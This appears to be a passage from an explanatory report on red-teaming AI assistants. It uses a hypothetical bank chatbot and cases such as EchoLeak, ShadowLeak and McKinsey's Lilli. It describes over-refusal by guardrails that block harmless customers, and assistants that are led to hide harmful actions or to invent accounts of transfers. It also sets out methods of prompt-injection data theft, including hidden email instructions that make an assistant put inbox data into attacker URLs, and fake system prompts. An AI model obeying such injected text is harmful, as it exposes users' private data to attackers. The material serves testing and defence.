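Some outputs are easy to judge. Dreadnode's puzzles issued a signed token for each solution, so nobody had to interpret a reply. At the bank, a simple rule can check whether the assistant disclosed the amount of B's last payment. It is harder to decide whether a remark about savings rates amounts to investment advice, and many tools use another model for such decisions. CSET found AI judges in more than half of the tools it examined. None had explicit facilities for human scoring, and CSET found nothing in the tools' documentation about how reliable the AI judges are. Microsoft warns that false positives are always possible and advises customers to review results before acting on them.

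The testers next try to reproduce each failure. A language model's output is usually partly random, so a message that worked once may not work again. Suppose the testers send it another 20 times and it works once. If they keep only failures that recur in most trials, they will discard a leak that a patient attacker could obtain in a few minutes. Keeping every failure that occurred once would also retain more of the judge's mistakes.

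Mulla and colleagues' data show how much persistence helps. Only 1.97% of individual messages to Dreadnode's puzzles succeeded, but users eventually solved 48.79% of the puzzles they tried.

To reproduce a failure, the bank's engineers need to know exactly what the testers sent. CSET contrasts full logs of prompts and replies with summary statistics such as an attack success rate. Statistics are easier to compare, but engineers cannot use them to rerun an attack or check the judge's decision.

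Finally, the testers group the failures and rate their severity. If 40 differently worded messages exploit the same missing permission check, the testers can report 40 critical failures or one, though the bank has to make the same repair either way.

### Fixing and retesting

The bank could respond to a leak by adding a line to the system prompt, setting a guardrail to block the wording that caused it, or making the balance tool check the customer's login. All three fixes might pass a retest that only replays the messages that succeeded before. A useful retest also includes new attempts, because new wording could still get past the prompt or the guardrail. The login check would block access to another customer's balance however the request was worded.

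It should also include ordinary requests, because an assistant that refuses everything is very hard to attack. OpenAI says this is why it checked GPT-5.6 for excessive refusals. Bullwinkel and colleagues recommend repeated rounds of attack and repair, partly because a repair can introduce new risks.

The assistant can change even when the bank's engineers do nothing, for example if the AI developer replaces the underlying model. In its product documentation, Microsoft recommends automated runs when a company chooses or upgrades a model, before it deploys an application, and on a schedule after deployment. Microsoft (2025) also promotes automated testing during development to catch regressions, which are faults that appear when engineers change something that used to work.

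Other products now support the same routine. Redmondmag's *Microsoft Open Sources AI Safety Tools for Agent Development* (2026) describes RAMPART, which lets engineers write attack scenarios as ordinary software tests. Microsoft built it to make safety a "continuous engineering discipline rather than a periodic checkpoint". According to Help Net Security's *ASAPP expands adversarial testing for enterprise AI systems*, ASAPP screens its customer-service AI for more than 50 types of vulnerability and tracks the attack success rate for each model update. Help Net Security's *Novee introduces autonomous AI red teaming to hunt LLM vulnerabilities* describes an attacking agent that companies can build into their software release process. These are product announcements, so they do not show how many companies retest at every update. In *GPT-Red Is Setting the Tone for the New Vendor AI Red Team*,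 Gartner analysts Schmidt and Xu (2026) nevertheless expect vendors that adopt strong automated red teaming to earn more trust.

In addition to retesting, OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 on attacks that GPT-Red generated, and several earlier models on attacks from GPT-Red's precursors. The attack that imitates a target's reasoning worked at least 95% of the time on GPT-5.1 but less than 10% of the time on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed on only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections.

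GPT-5.6 did less well on indirect injections that Wallace and colleagues had kept out of its training. Some came from unfamiliar settings, and others had been especially effective against earlier models. GPT-5.6 resisted more than half of the attacks in each group, and 89% in its best group. These attacks were different and often harder, so the gap does not measure the effect of training alone. But the 0.05% figure is a poor guide to how GPT-5.6 would handle attacks unlike those in its training.

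## Data leakage and prompt injection

A retest can confirm that a bank has closed a leak only if the testers know how the data got out. The system might show another customer's balance because a permission check is missing, because someone planted an instruction in a payment reference, or because the model made the number up. The first two causes need different repairs, and the third is not a leak.

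### How data gets out

Suppose a bank's engineers build the search index for its AI assistant from every document the bank owns, and the search runs under the software's own account instead of the customer's. A customer asks why the bank froze his card, and the assistant answers from the staff-only fraud procedure. He gets this information without tricking the model, because the retrieval software does not check his permissions before giving the model the document.

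Tools can also have access to more data than the user should see, like the balance lookup that had a master login to every account. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated medical clerk with access to the records of 100 patients. Its lookup tool takes a patient's number, and the only safeguard is an instruction in the system prompt never to look up anyone but the current user.

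The system prompt can also leak, since it is part of the model's input. Leaking a line about the assistant's tone would not harm the bank, but a list of internal tools or the conditions for waiving an overdraft fee would help an attacker plan. If the system prompt contains a password, anyone who can get the model to repeat its instructions could get the password too.

Data can also cross from one customer to another through the software around the model. Some applications save answers for reuse. If the bank's application looks up saved answers only by the wording of the question, customer B could ask "What is my balance?" and receive the answer saved for customer A. A supplier that serves several companies from one search index also risks leaking data between them.

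In all these cases the data appears on the screen of someone using the assistant. An outsider can obtain it through a web address, because an address can include extra text, which the server records when it receives a request. If the model writes a link with the customer's balance in the address, clicking the link sends the balance to whoever runs that server. Many chat windows load images automatically, so an image address may send the data without a click.

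*Trust No AI* (2024) describes an early case in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant for Office programs. A phishing email made Copilot search the user's inbox and put what it found into a link as invisible characters. A researcher reported the flaw in early 2024 and Microsoft fixed it that July. Amazon dealt with a similar flaw in its Q for Business assistant by no longer displaying links.

That repair does not help if the assistant can open web pages itself. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes ShadowLeak, a flaw in ChatGPT's Deep Research feature when a user had connected it to Gmail. An email with visually hidden instructions could make the feature collect inbox data, add it to an attacker's URL, and open that URL. The request came from the provider's servers, so the user's browser and the company's monitoring software might have no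 record of it.

Simon Willison (2025) argues that data theft through prompt injection requires three conditions, which he calls the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to malicious text, and a way to send data out. A bank can therefore block this kind of theft by removing any one of the three. But an assistant that can't read accounts, incoming payments or the web would be of little use, so most companies keep all three and try to control them.

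### Direct and indirect injection

In a direct injection, a customer might tell the bank's assistant that its rules have changed and that it may now discuss other people's accounts. An indirect injection can take effect much later. If an outsider puts an instruction in the reference line of a payment, nothing happens until the account holder asks the assistant for last week's payments. The account holder has done nothing unusual and may not notice anything wrong. US government testers call indirect injection "agent hijacking" when the target is an AI agent, a model that acts through tools.

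Programmers long ago faced a similar problem with databases, called SQL injection. Programs send commands to databases in a language called SQL. If a program builds a command by pasting in what the user typed, the user can type SQL that changes what the command does. The standard defence is to send the command with blanks where the user's values belong, and send the values separately, so the database never treats a value as part of the command.

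A language model receives the system prompt, the payment reference and the customer's question as one sequence of text, with no way to pass them as separate values. Reddy and Gujral (2025) add in *EchoLeak* that engineers cannot check a prompt as strictly as structured input, because an instruction in ordinary language has no fixed form. "Please include the account summary for compliance" could be a manager's note or an attack.

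Developers label the parts of the sequence and train models to give some parts more authority than others. This makes injection harder, but the trained model only tends to follow this ranking and can still break it. Attackers exploit this by writing text that looks like a label. Zou and colleagues found that variants of one method, a fake system prompt inside the attacker's text, worked on every model and in every scenario they tested. Reddy and Gujral suggest putting tags around text from outside and telling the model never to obey anything between them. That defence depends on the model following the developer's instruction over the attacker's, which the attack is designed to prevent.

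The bank also could not simply forbid its assistant to act on outside text. A customer may upload a letter from his landlord and ask the assistant to set up the rent payment it describes. He wants the model to use the amount and date in the letter but not to follow a request further down for his account history. A person would usually distinguish the two from context. A model often does too, but it sometimes fails, and an attacker can make repeated attempts.

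### Proving a leak with a planted marker

Testers can prove a leak by planting a marker, a string that exists in only one place. At the bank, they might generate 16 random letters and digits and store them as the reference of a payment in test customer B's account. They first log in as B and check that the assistant can find the payment. Without this check, finding no leak might only mean that nobody had loaded B's record into the test copy. Then they log in as test customer A and attack, without typing the marker themselves, because the assistant might repeat it.

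After the attack, the testers search for the marker in the assistant's replies, the model's inputs, the tool logs and the network traffic. If the marker is in the model's input during A's session, a tool or the retrieval software has failed to enforce A's permissions, even if the model does not repeat it. If it is in a reply, A has received B's data. If it is in a request to an outside address, the data has left the bank. The testers should run the server at that address themselves, because in a case like ShadowLeak the request would not pass through the bank's network.

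Testers can put a different marker in the system prompt, a staff document and user B's account, so they can tell which of the three leaked. To test for indirect injection, they can log in as B and plant an instruction in an incoming payment. The system fails if it sends the account's marker to the testers' server, but not if it shows the marker to B, who is entitled to see it.

A search for the exact string will miss a marker that the model has encoded in Base64, split across two messages or left out of a paraphrase. Testers can also search for common encodings and plant a distinctive fact beside the marker. For example, if B's invented payment went to a harp repairer and the assistant tells A that B recently had an instrument mended, it has leaked the payment without repeating the string. If the marker never turns up, testers can conclude only that these attempts failed.

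### Invented personal data

A language model will sometimes make up a plausible answer when asked for information it does not have. If one person asks for the last four digits of another person's card, the assistant may invent four digits. A judge that flags anything in the format of a card number would record this as a leak.

Comparing the reply with B's real card is of limited help because invented digits can match by chance. If the assistant invents four random digits in each of 8,000 attempts, the chance that at least one set matches B's card is about 55%, even though the assistant never had access to it. A marker of 16 random letters and digits has about 8 million billion billion possible values, so the testers can ignore the chance of a lucky guess.

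An engineer may also close the report on a real leak, assuming that the model invented the name, address and balance in the transcript. Testers without access to the database cannot tell whether the data is real unless they know what is in the record.

Invented data can still do harm, for instance if the assistant tells A that B is in debt. But a stricter permission check would not prevent this, because there was no access to block. Checking actions as well as replies helps to separate real leaks from invented ones. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) ran a contest with 41 scenarios, described in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* In 39 of them, a program checked whether the model had actually taken the harmful action, so a made-up account of it would not pass.

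### EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot

In January 2025, Aim Security reported to Microsoft that an outsider could steal a company's data by emailing one of its employees. Aim named the flaw EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711). Accounts of the flaw call it "zero-click" because the employee did not have to open an attachment or click on anything.

The attack met the three conditions Willison lists. Copilot could read the employee's mail and files, the attacker could add text to these by sending an email, and Copilot's replies could trigger a request to an outside server. When the employee later asked Copilot a question, it retrieved the attacker's email along with internal material, followed the instructions in the email and encoded internal data in such a request. Aim's researchers got past Microsoft's filter for injected instructions, its filter for links and its restriction on which sites the chat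 window could contact.

Copilot's permissions did not fail in the ordinary sense. Aim, quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's article *Microsoft 365 Copilot*, explains that Copilot gives users access only to their own files. Everything Copilot retrieved was material that the employee, but not the attacker, was entitled to see. A staff assistant with this flaw could still pass if the bank tested it only by logging in as a junior employee and asking for the directors' papers.

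Microsoft finished fixing the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, so customers had nothing to install. Aim and Microsoft made the flaw public on 11 June. Three days later, the US cybersecurity agency CISA entered "none" for exploitation in the record published by the vulnerability database GCVE (2025). Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known case of prompt injection "weaponized" to take data from a production AI system. At most, it was the first demonstration of this by researchers, and even then it closely resembled earlier attacks. Willison describes it as an extended variant of attacks already seen in a dozen products, and the earlier Copilot flaw differed mainly in needing a click.

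The record also gives the flaw two severity scores, 9.3 out of 10 (critical) from Microsoft and 7.5 (high) from the US National Vulnerability Database. Both scores reflect a high loss of confidentiality and an attack that needs no login or user action. Microsoft also judged that the flaw affects resources beyond the component that contains it and that an attacker could alter some data. A tester would therefore report a critical failure under Microsoft's score but not under the database's.

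### The reported breach of McKinsey's Lilli

Lilli is an assistant that the consultancy McKinsey built for its own staff. On 9 March 2026 the security start-up CodeWall published *How We Hacked McKinsey's AI Platform*, which describes how its automated agent attacked Lilli on 28 February. CodeWall says the agent started with only a domain name and had read and write access to Lilli's whole production database within two hours. CodeWall's founder, Paul Price, told the technology news site The Stack that the attack used $20 worth of tokens, the units of text by which AI developers charge.

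The agent got in through SQL injection, an ordinary web flaw. It found public documentation for more than 200 endpoints, the addresses at which Lilli's software accepted requests, and 22 of them did not require a login. One of the 22 wrote users' searches to the database. According to CodeWall, the software sent the search values separately from the SQL command, which is the standard defence, but inserted the names of the data fields directly into the command. The agent used those names to inject its own SQL. The attack did not require manipulating Lilli's language model, so conversing with Lilli would not have tested this route.

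CodeWall says it could access material including 46.5 million chat messages, 728,000 files and 57,000 user accounts. It also says the agent found 95 configurations of the AI models, including system prompts. The agent reportedly read individual employees' search histories by combining the SQL injection with a missing ownership check. If so, a single attack exposed system prompts and other users' data without prompt injection.

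It is less clear how much data the agent read. Kiledjian (2026), in *CodeWall says it hacked McKinsey's AI platform*, considers the flaw credible but criticizes CodeWall for publishing no screenshots or other proof. He distinguishes between data that an attacker could have reached, opened and taken away. A query can count the 46.5 million rows in a table without returning any of them, so CodeWall's totals may describe only the data that an attacker could have reached.

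McKinsey's *Statement on strengthening safeguards within the Lilli tool* (2026), dated 11 March, confirms the vulnerability and says the company fixed it "within hours". McKinsey's investigation, with help from an outside forensics firm, found "no evidence" that CodeWall or any other unauthorised party had accessed client data or confidential client information. The company did not dispute CodeWall's totals or say whether the agent had read employees' messages.

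The accounts differ more sharply over the files. A person close to McKinsey told the Financial Times (*McKinsey rushes to fix AI system after hacker exposes flaws*) that the files were stored separately and "never at risk". CodeWall wrote that it had found the file names and a direct download address. Both accounts could be right if downloading the files required a further login.

Later summaries blurred these differences. The OECD incident monitor's entry on the case, *AI Agent Breaches McKinsey's Internal AI Platform, Exposing Sensitive Data* (2026), includes an AI-generated summary with the claim that "no client data was compromised". McKinsey had claimed only that it found no evidence of access, and the strength of that claim depends on how completely Lilli's logs recorded what the agent did. If marker records had been planted in the tables, CodeWall could have proved that it had read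 a particular table by quoting a marker from it, although one marker would not show how much else it had read.

Kiledjian also doubts the two-hour figure, because extracting data through this kind of flaw is usually slow, though he accepts that Lilli's detailed error messages could have sped it up. Price told The Stack that McKinsey's staff read and amended the post before publication. That would make a gross error less likely, but the claim rests on Price's account, and CodeWall used the same post to look for early customers. The figure also measures the time to full database access rather than to first failure, which must have come earlier.

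CodeWall's most serious claim is that an attacker could have changed how Lilli advised McKinsey's consultants, because the assistant's system prompts were in the database CodeWall's agent could write to. CodeWall does not say it changed any prompts. It says such a change would leave no log trail, while Kiledjian replies that a well-run company might record it.

### Two public competitions

EchoLeak and Lilli show what a single attack can do, but not how often attacks succeed. The best public evidence on success rates comes from two contests run by Gray Swan, a company that tests AI security. Sponsors included the UK AI Security Institute and several AI developers. Zou and colleagues report on the first contest, held in March and April 2025, and Dziemian and colleagues report on the second.

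| | Zou and colleagues | Dziemian and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Kind of injection | Direct and indirect | Indirect only |
| Participants | Almost 2,000 | 464 |
| Attempts | About 1.8 million | 271,588 |
| Models | 22 | 13 |
| Scenarios | 44 | 41, of which 37 are in the main results |
| Successes | Over 62,000 | 8,648 |

In the 2025 contest, participants attacked agents with simulated tools in settings such as shops and clinics, without knowing which model they faced. Software judged the entries first, and government experts could rule on appeals. Participants broke every model in every scenario. Indirect attacks succeeded in 27.1% of sessions and direct ones in 5.7%. The two kinds of attack used different scenarios, so part of that gap may come from easier goals for the indirect attacks. Still, indirect attacks succeeded more often in all three kinds of violation for which Zou and colleagues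 give both rates.

Zou and colleagues then selected 4,700 of the stronger attacks and ran them on 19 models. With one attempt per scenario, models failed in 20% to 60% of the scenarios, and with ten attempts most failed in nearly all of them. These attacks had already worked on some model, so an attacker starting from nothing would need more tries. But criminals can also reuse successful attacks, and one template worked in 58% of the scenarios on Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash with only the goal changed.

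Dziemian and colleagues set a harder task. The attacker had to make the model take a harmful action and, in most scenarios, give no sign of it in its final reply. In one scenario, a marketing email told an assistant to mark a message about an urgent contract deadline as read and leave it out of its summary, so the user would miss the deadline.

On this task, attackers succeeded most often against Gemini 2.5 Pro, in 8.5% of attempts and at least once in each of the 37 scenarios. They succeeded least often against Claude Opus 4.5, in 0.5% of attempts and at least once in 13 scenarios. The requirement to hide the attack lowered these rates. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, but only about half of those also met the conditions on the reply. For Claude Opus 4.5 the share was about a quarter, which implies a rate of roughly 2% for the action alone. The bank would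 also want to know the rate for the action alone, because a fraudulent refund costs the same whether or not the assistant mentions it.

Neither contest supports the idea that a more capable model is automatically safer. Dziemian and colleagues found only a weak and statistically insignificant link between attackers' success and the models' scores on a difficult science test. Kimi K2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had similar scores, but attackers succeeded 4.8% of the time against Kimi and 8.5% against Gemini. Within the Claude 4.5 family, however, the most capable model was the most resistant to attack.

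The choice of attacks affects the results as much as the choice of model. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on other models, the 44 that had succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 worked 44% to 81% of the time on the other models. None of those that had succeeded against Alibaba's Qwen3 VL worked on Claude Opus 4.5. Attacks collected from weak models are therefore an especially poor test of a strong one.

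The organisers had asked developers to turn off guardrails, and participants could see the conversation and the exact action they had to cause. A stranger writing a payment reference would have neither advantage. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat their rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks. They did not test gradual escalation, which might have succeeded more often.

The results of the two contests do not show that indirect injection became much less effective. The first contest's 27.1% is a share of sessions, while the second's 3.2% (8,648 successes) is a share of attempts, under a stricter definition of success. Gray Swan has since repeated the second contest several times. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI developer Reflection, lists rounds in the first quarter of 2026 and in April, June, July and August, followed by a bug bounty on agents in production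 use.

### Counting means and outcomes

Injection is a means of attack and leakage is one possible outcome, so the totals under each heading depend on how the testers label their findings. Suppose the bank's testers find ten incidents. An injected instruction caused a leak in four of them and an unauthorised refund in three. In the other three, retrieval ignored the customer's permissions and leaked data without any injection.

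| Counting rule | Injection | Leakage |
|---|---|---|
| One label each, injection first | 7 | 3 |
| One label each, leakage first | 3 | 7 |
| Every label that applies | 7 | 7 |

Two testers could review the same ten incidents and disagree on whether the bank's main problem is injection or leakage. The third rule produces 14 labels for these incidents, so a reader who counted each label as a separate incident would overstate the total by 40%.

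EchoLeak's public record has this ambiguity, because the title describes the outcome ("Information Disclosure Vulnerability") while the formal weakness class, injection, describes the means. The class has also changed. An August 2025 version from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), lists the narrower class of command injection. Reddy and Gujral match the steps of the attack to at least five categories in OWASP's list of the top ten risks for language-model applications, including prompt injection, sensitive information disclosure and excessive agency.

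The Lilli leak involved SQL injection rather than prompt injection, but a search of incident reports for "injection" would still find it. The OECD monitor and the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1412* both include it among AI incidents because an AI system was the attacker, the target or both. Someone counting failures of language models would have to exclude it. Zscaler's 33% for its privacy probe measures neither data leakage nor prompt injection, because the probe tests whether an assistant will help with things like surveillance.

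Testers can avoid the problem by recording the means and the outcome of each incident separately. Trust No AI classifies prompt injections by outcome, according to whether they damage confidentiality, integrity or availability. Zou and colleagues classify by both means and outcome, and report that confidentiality breaches had a success rate of 7.8% by direct injection and 29.8% by indirect injection. With the ten incidents recorded this way, the bank's engineers could see which seven involved an injected instruction, and its privacy staff which seven might require a letter to a customer.

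## Policy bypass, off-topic answers and biased output

An assistant can fail a test without leaking data or following an injected instruction. Whether a reply counts as a policy bypass depends on whose rules the tester applies.

### Three kinds of rule

The developer of a model sets safety rules for everyone who uses it. If someone gets the bank's assistant to write a text message that looks like a fraud alert and asks for a PIN, the assistant has broken the developer's rule against helping with fraud. People who receive the message may lose money.

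The law applies whatever the developer or the bank has written. In many countries, a lender may not treat customers worse because of their ethnic origin. If the assistant tells customers with English names about a cheap loan but steers customers with Nigerian names and the same income towards an expensive one, the second group pays more and the bank may face a fine.

The bank's own rules protect its commercial interests and limit what the assistant does. For example, the assistant must stay on the subject of banking and must not recommend competitors or promise refunds. If it recommends a rival's savings account, the bank loses a deposit, but the customer may earn more interest. If it promises a refund without authorisation, the bank loses money by paying it, or the customer loses money because the bank refuses.

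Zscaler's chart puts failure rates for bias, off-topic answers and promoting competitors side by side, even though a bank can drop its own rule against promoting competitors but must comply with discrimination law.

Testers can also miss bias if they read replies one at a time. Zscaler's bias probe checks for prejudiced language, but both loan replies could be polite. A tester would have to send the same request under different names and compare the results to find the difference. AI Verify Foundation's *Assurance Pilot Main Report* (2025) describes a Singapore testing programme in which MIND Interview, whose software screens job candidates, chose to compare groups by impact ratio. This ratio divides one group's selection rate by the rate for the group selected most often. If the software passes 30% of women and 50% of men, the ratio for women is 0.6. MIND Interview chose ratios by sex, by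 race and by the two combined, since software can treat women fairly on average and still reject most women of one race.

### Moffatt v. Air Canada

An answer that misstates company policy can also make the company legally liable. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that customers who had already travelled could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but it linked to a page that gave the opposite rule. Moffatt bought two flights for 1,630.36 Canadian dollars, and the airline refused to refund the difference between that price and the bereavement fare.

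In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal ordered the airline to pay $650.88 in damages, or $812.02 with interest and fees. Air Canada had argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, including a chatbot. The tribunal held that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that customers had no reason to check one part of the site against another.

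Nobody had attacked the chatbot, so a test consisting only of jailbreaks could easily have missed the flaw. A tester with the written policy could have found it by asking whether a passenger may apply after travelling.

Moffatt won because the tribunal found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, so the decision does not make companies liable for every chatbot error. The airline also relied on contract terms that it never submitted, which leaves open whether a well-drafted disclaimer would have protected it. Air Canada did not explain how the chatbot worked, so the case may not have involved a language model. Business Law Today notes that the ruling was not a court decision, but treats it as a reminder that companies remain liable for their AI tools.

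### Writing tests from the company's policy

*Beyond Single-Policy* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes COPAL, a program that turns a company's rules into tests. It breaks each policy into clauses that state when a rule applies, which part of the reply it governs and what it requires or forbids. It then writes a customer's question to which two or more clauses apply, and lists what the reply must include and avoid. A reply fails if it omits any required item or contains any forbidden one.

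For example, a customer might ask a bank's AI assistant which savings account would be best for an inheritance of £40,000. The bank lets the assistant describe accounts but not give personal financial advice. The test would therefore require the assistant to give the interest rates and withdrawal terms without recommending an account. An assistant that picks an account fails, and so does one that says only that it cannot give financial advice.

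Without the bank's policy, the tester has to decide where description ends and advice begins. A judge with general instructions might treat any comparison of accounts as advice. The assistant might fail a standard competitor probe for explaining how to move money to another bank, even if the bank wants it to help with that. The tester's defaults can also leave out what the company cares about most. Fourtitude, which supplies a customer-service chatbot to public bodies and utilities in Malaysia, was concerned about content that might offend religious, cultural or racial sensitivities there, so its testers had to write attacks for that setting. Singapore's AI Safety Institute says in *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026) that the more specific an application is, the more its company's policies and its industry's regulations determine what counts as harmful.

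Testing each rule separately also misses errors that appear when policies combine. Liu and colleagues examined 1,000 cases from deployed chatbots and found that 47.6% involved more than one policy. Errors were about three times as common in those cases. They then had nine models play the assistants of 30 invented companies. Across 900 questions that combined policies, the models gave wrong replies 33.1% of the time, ranging from 15.9% for GPT-5.5 to 49.3% for the worst model. When Liu and colleagues tested five of the models on the same requirements one at a time, the error rates were only 2.4% to 4.2%.

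Seven of the nine models did worst when they had to ask for something before they could answer. At the bank, that could mean checking a customer's identity before discussing a disputed payment.

The ranking of the models is less reliable than the gap between single and combined rules. GPT-5.5 also wrote the questions, which may have helped it achieve the lowest error rate. Gemini 3 Flash interpreted the policies and judged the replies, so one misreading could have affected both the test and the verdict.

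### Test prompts that break no rule

A test can cite a written policy and still contain requests that the policy allows. Chouldechova and colleagues re-examined 160 prompts, ten in each of 16 categories, that Chu and colleagues had published as violations of AI companies' usage policies. Chu and colleagues had reported that the prompts succeeded 31% to 52% of the time without a jailbreak, depending on the model. The models may have been unsafe, but some of the prompts were harmless, such as one in the adult content category that asks for tips on using adult dating apps.

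Chouldechova and colleagues compared all ten "political activities" prompts with the version of OpenAI's policy that probably applied at the time. That policy prohibited political campaigning and lobbying, including producing campaign material aimed at particular demographic groups. Only one prompt, about targeting undecided voters with AI-generated messages, would clearly lead to a violation if the model complied. Seven were borderline and two did not break the policy.

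Many of the prompts were questions about whether the model could do something prohibited, and they didn't include enough detail for it to do so. One was about whether it could provide persuasive scripts for phoning constituents. Meta's Llama 3 produced a template with blanks for the candidate's name, office and district, which Chouldechova and colleagues thought too generic to call persuasive. Llama 3 refused the one request that was a clear violation.

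Prompts like these can make a failure rate almost meaningless. Suppose a model refuses the one clear violation and answers the other nine prompts. A tester who counts all ten as violations would report a failure rate of 90%. The rate would be zero out of one if only the clear violation counted, and seven out of eight, or 88%, if the seven borderline prompts counted too. With all ten counted, a second model that answers every prompt would have a failure rate of 100%, only ten points worse than the first, although only the second model clearly broke the policy.

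Chouldechova and colleagues rated the prompts themselves, and other readers might rate some of the borderline ones differently. OpenAI's policy also prohibited "facilitating" the listed activities, which could cover general advice. The bank can settle such disputes by having its compliance staff rate every prompt before the test. Otherwise, it may train its assistant to refuse questions that its own policy allows, since a model that refuses all ten political prompts gets a perfect score.

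### Refusing legitimate customers

A customer might write to the bank's assistant, "Someone rang pretending to be from the bank and I gave him my PIN." The message resembles a phishing attempt, so a guardrail tuned to do well on phishing tests may block it just when the customer needs help, an error called over-refusal.

Developers find it hard to make a guardrail catch more harmful requests without also blocking more harmless ones. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026) describes a guardrail whose developers added training data six times and changed the training objective once. Repeatedly, the guardrail caught more disguised harmful requests but blocked more disguised harmless ones, or the reverse, and none of the changes removed the trade-off.

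The share of harmless messages a guardrail blocks depends on what customers ask. *PGuard* (2026) reports tests of several versions of another guardrail on harmless text from real-world traffic. On average, they blocked 3.7% to 5.1% of users' messages and 2.3% to 2.8% of replies. If the bank's customers sent 10,000 harmless messages a day, a guardrail with those rates would stop about 370 to 505 of them before the model answered. On two public test sets of harmless requests that are easy to mistake for harmful ones, they blocked an average of 6% to 15% of users' messages.

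*When LLM Defenses Backfire* (2026) similarly found more refusals on one of those test sets than on 1,000 safe queries from real users. The effect of some defences also varied greatly between models. The bank therefore needs to measure over-refusal on its own assistant, using questions its customers ask.

Combining safeguards can sharply increase the share of harmless prompts that a model leaves unanswered. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) tested this with 100 harmless prompts. The model left 8% unanswered without any safeguards, 39% with an added instruction that primed it to refuse, and 83% and 82% with two combinations of safeguards.

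*CivicShield* (2026), a design for government chatbots, gives a lower figure, but it is an estimate. If the filters' errors were independent, together they would wrongly refuse 7.8% of queries, a rate the paper calls unacceptable for public services. The paper proposes letting most warnings raise a risk score without blocking the message, which would bring the rate below 3% if only about 30% of flagged queries were blocked.

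Most of these figures describe guardrails and models, not complete applications. Liu and colleagues come closer, because their test counts both forbidden answers and missing help as errors. In their invented companies, most failing replies made only one of these errors. They also put 30 questions to each of three deployed municipal chatbots, and 44 of the 90 replies failed. They chose questions that combine several policies, so residents with simpler questions would probably see fewer errors. They did not compare the chatbots before and after tuning, so the result does not show how many more refusals a city would accept in return for fewer violations.

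### Singapore's Global AI Assurance Pilot

The Singapore programme put real applications through tests based on their owners' requirements. The AI Verify Foundation, a non-profit subsidiary of a government agency, launched it in February 2025 and brought together 17 organisations and 16 specialist testing firms. Each organisation had to submit an application that was live or about to go live, and an outside firm had to test the whole application, not just its model.

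The organisations chose which risks mattered. The AI Verify Foundation's tally lists inaccurate or unreliable answers for 15 applications, breaches of specific regulations or compliance rules for nine, content safety for nine, and security for only three. Security may have ranked so low because most of the applications served employees and had a person checking the output. A bank with a public chatbot might have different priorities.

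Standard Chartered's application drafts emails for relationship managers to send to wealthy clients. The bank's main concerns included the rules on investment advice, and its chosen measures included how often drafts contained invented or contradictory statements. The pilot also showed that defining such a measure can involve an unstated policy choice. For instance, "faithfulness" may mean that the company's documents support a reply, or only that they do not contradict it. If the bank's documents do not mention refunds of late fees, an invented promise of a refund fails under the first meaning and passes under the second.

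Standard benchmarks were of little use for such requirements. Testers used them on five of the 17 applications, mostly for general risks such as toxic content. They used red teaming on seven, test data written for the application on nine, and simulations of unusual but harmless use on ten. Participants had trouble finding or producing suitable test data for 13 of the 17.

AI Verify Foundation's *CAG x Prism Eval x Guardrails* (2025) describes how Changi Airport had its public chatbot, AskMax, tested for unsafe answers and unnecessary refusals. PRISM Eval sent about 27,000 adversarial prompts in six categories, including hate and illegal activities. Guardrails AI simulated about 100 conversations on each topic in the airport's knowledge base. One of its automated judges checked whether AskMax refused questions it could have answered from the knowledge base. The testers needed three or four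 rounds of changes before the judges' decisions matched the airport's criteria.

PRISM Eval reported the average number of steps needed to get an undesirable reply from AskMax. There was no accepted standard for how many steps a public chatbot should withstand, so the airport judged the results against its own expectations.

The organisers did not ask to see any test results, so the pilot produced advice on methods but no failure rates. Deciding what to test took up much of the time, and most testers ran only a few hundred cases. To have 99.99% confidence of catching a failure that occurs 0.01% of the time, a tester would need about 92,000 independent prompts, not the roughly 10,000 that Safeer Mohiuddin of Guardrails AI gives in a guest article in the main report. A tester would have a 63% chance of catching it with 10,000 prompts and about a 3% chance with 300.

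## Deciding what counts as a failure and as a critical one

Testers can't carefully read 92,000 replies, so they usually use software to judge most of them. A judge decides whether each attempt succeeded, and the testers then decide how serious each resulting failure is. Either decision can change the assessment's results even when the assistant's behavior is the same.

### Four ways to judge an attempt

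Suppose a tester logs in to a copy of the bank's assistant as customer A and tries to make it send £500 from customer B's account. The assistant replies, "Done, I've sent £500." The simplest judge is a string match, a rule that searches the reply for fixed text such as "sent £500". Another rule counts the attack as a success unless the reply contains a refusal phrase like "I can't help with that". String matching is fast and always gives the same verdict on the same text, but a small change in wording can make the verdict wrong.

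A human reviewer would understand the reply however the assistant phrased it, but people are slow and sometimes disagree. A model judge receives the goal, the reply and written criteria, and returns a verdict. It can handle unexpected wording and judge thousands of replies in an afternoon.

All three can be wrong here if they rely only on the reply, because the assistant may have made up the transfer. The fourth method is to check the system's state, in this case by looking for the payment in the copy's ledger. If no money left B's account, the attempt failed. Checking the ledger would also catch an assistant that called the payment tool and then politely refused.

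A state check detects only the failures its author anticipated. A program that watches B's account would miss a transfer from C's. System state also doesn't show whether a sentence is biased, so testers have to rely on people or a model judge for many policy failures.

Model judges seem better at questions about specific events. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) compared three of them with human reviewers on 200 records of AI agents writing software. The models agreed strongly with the reviewers on whether an agent had read certain files or interfered with its environment. They had more trouble deciding whether the agent had followed its instructions, because that required tracking every action through a long log and working out the combined result.

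### How judge errors distort a success rate

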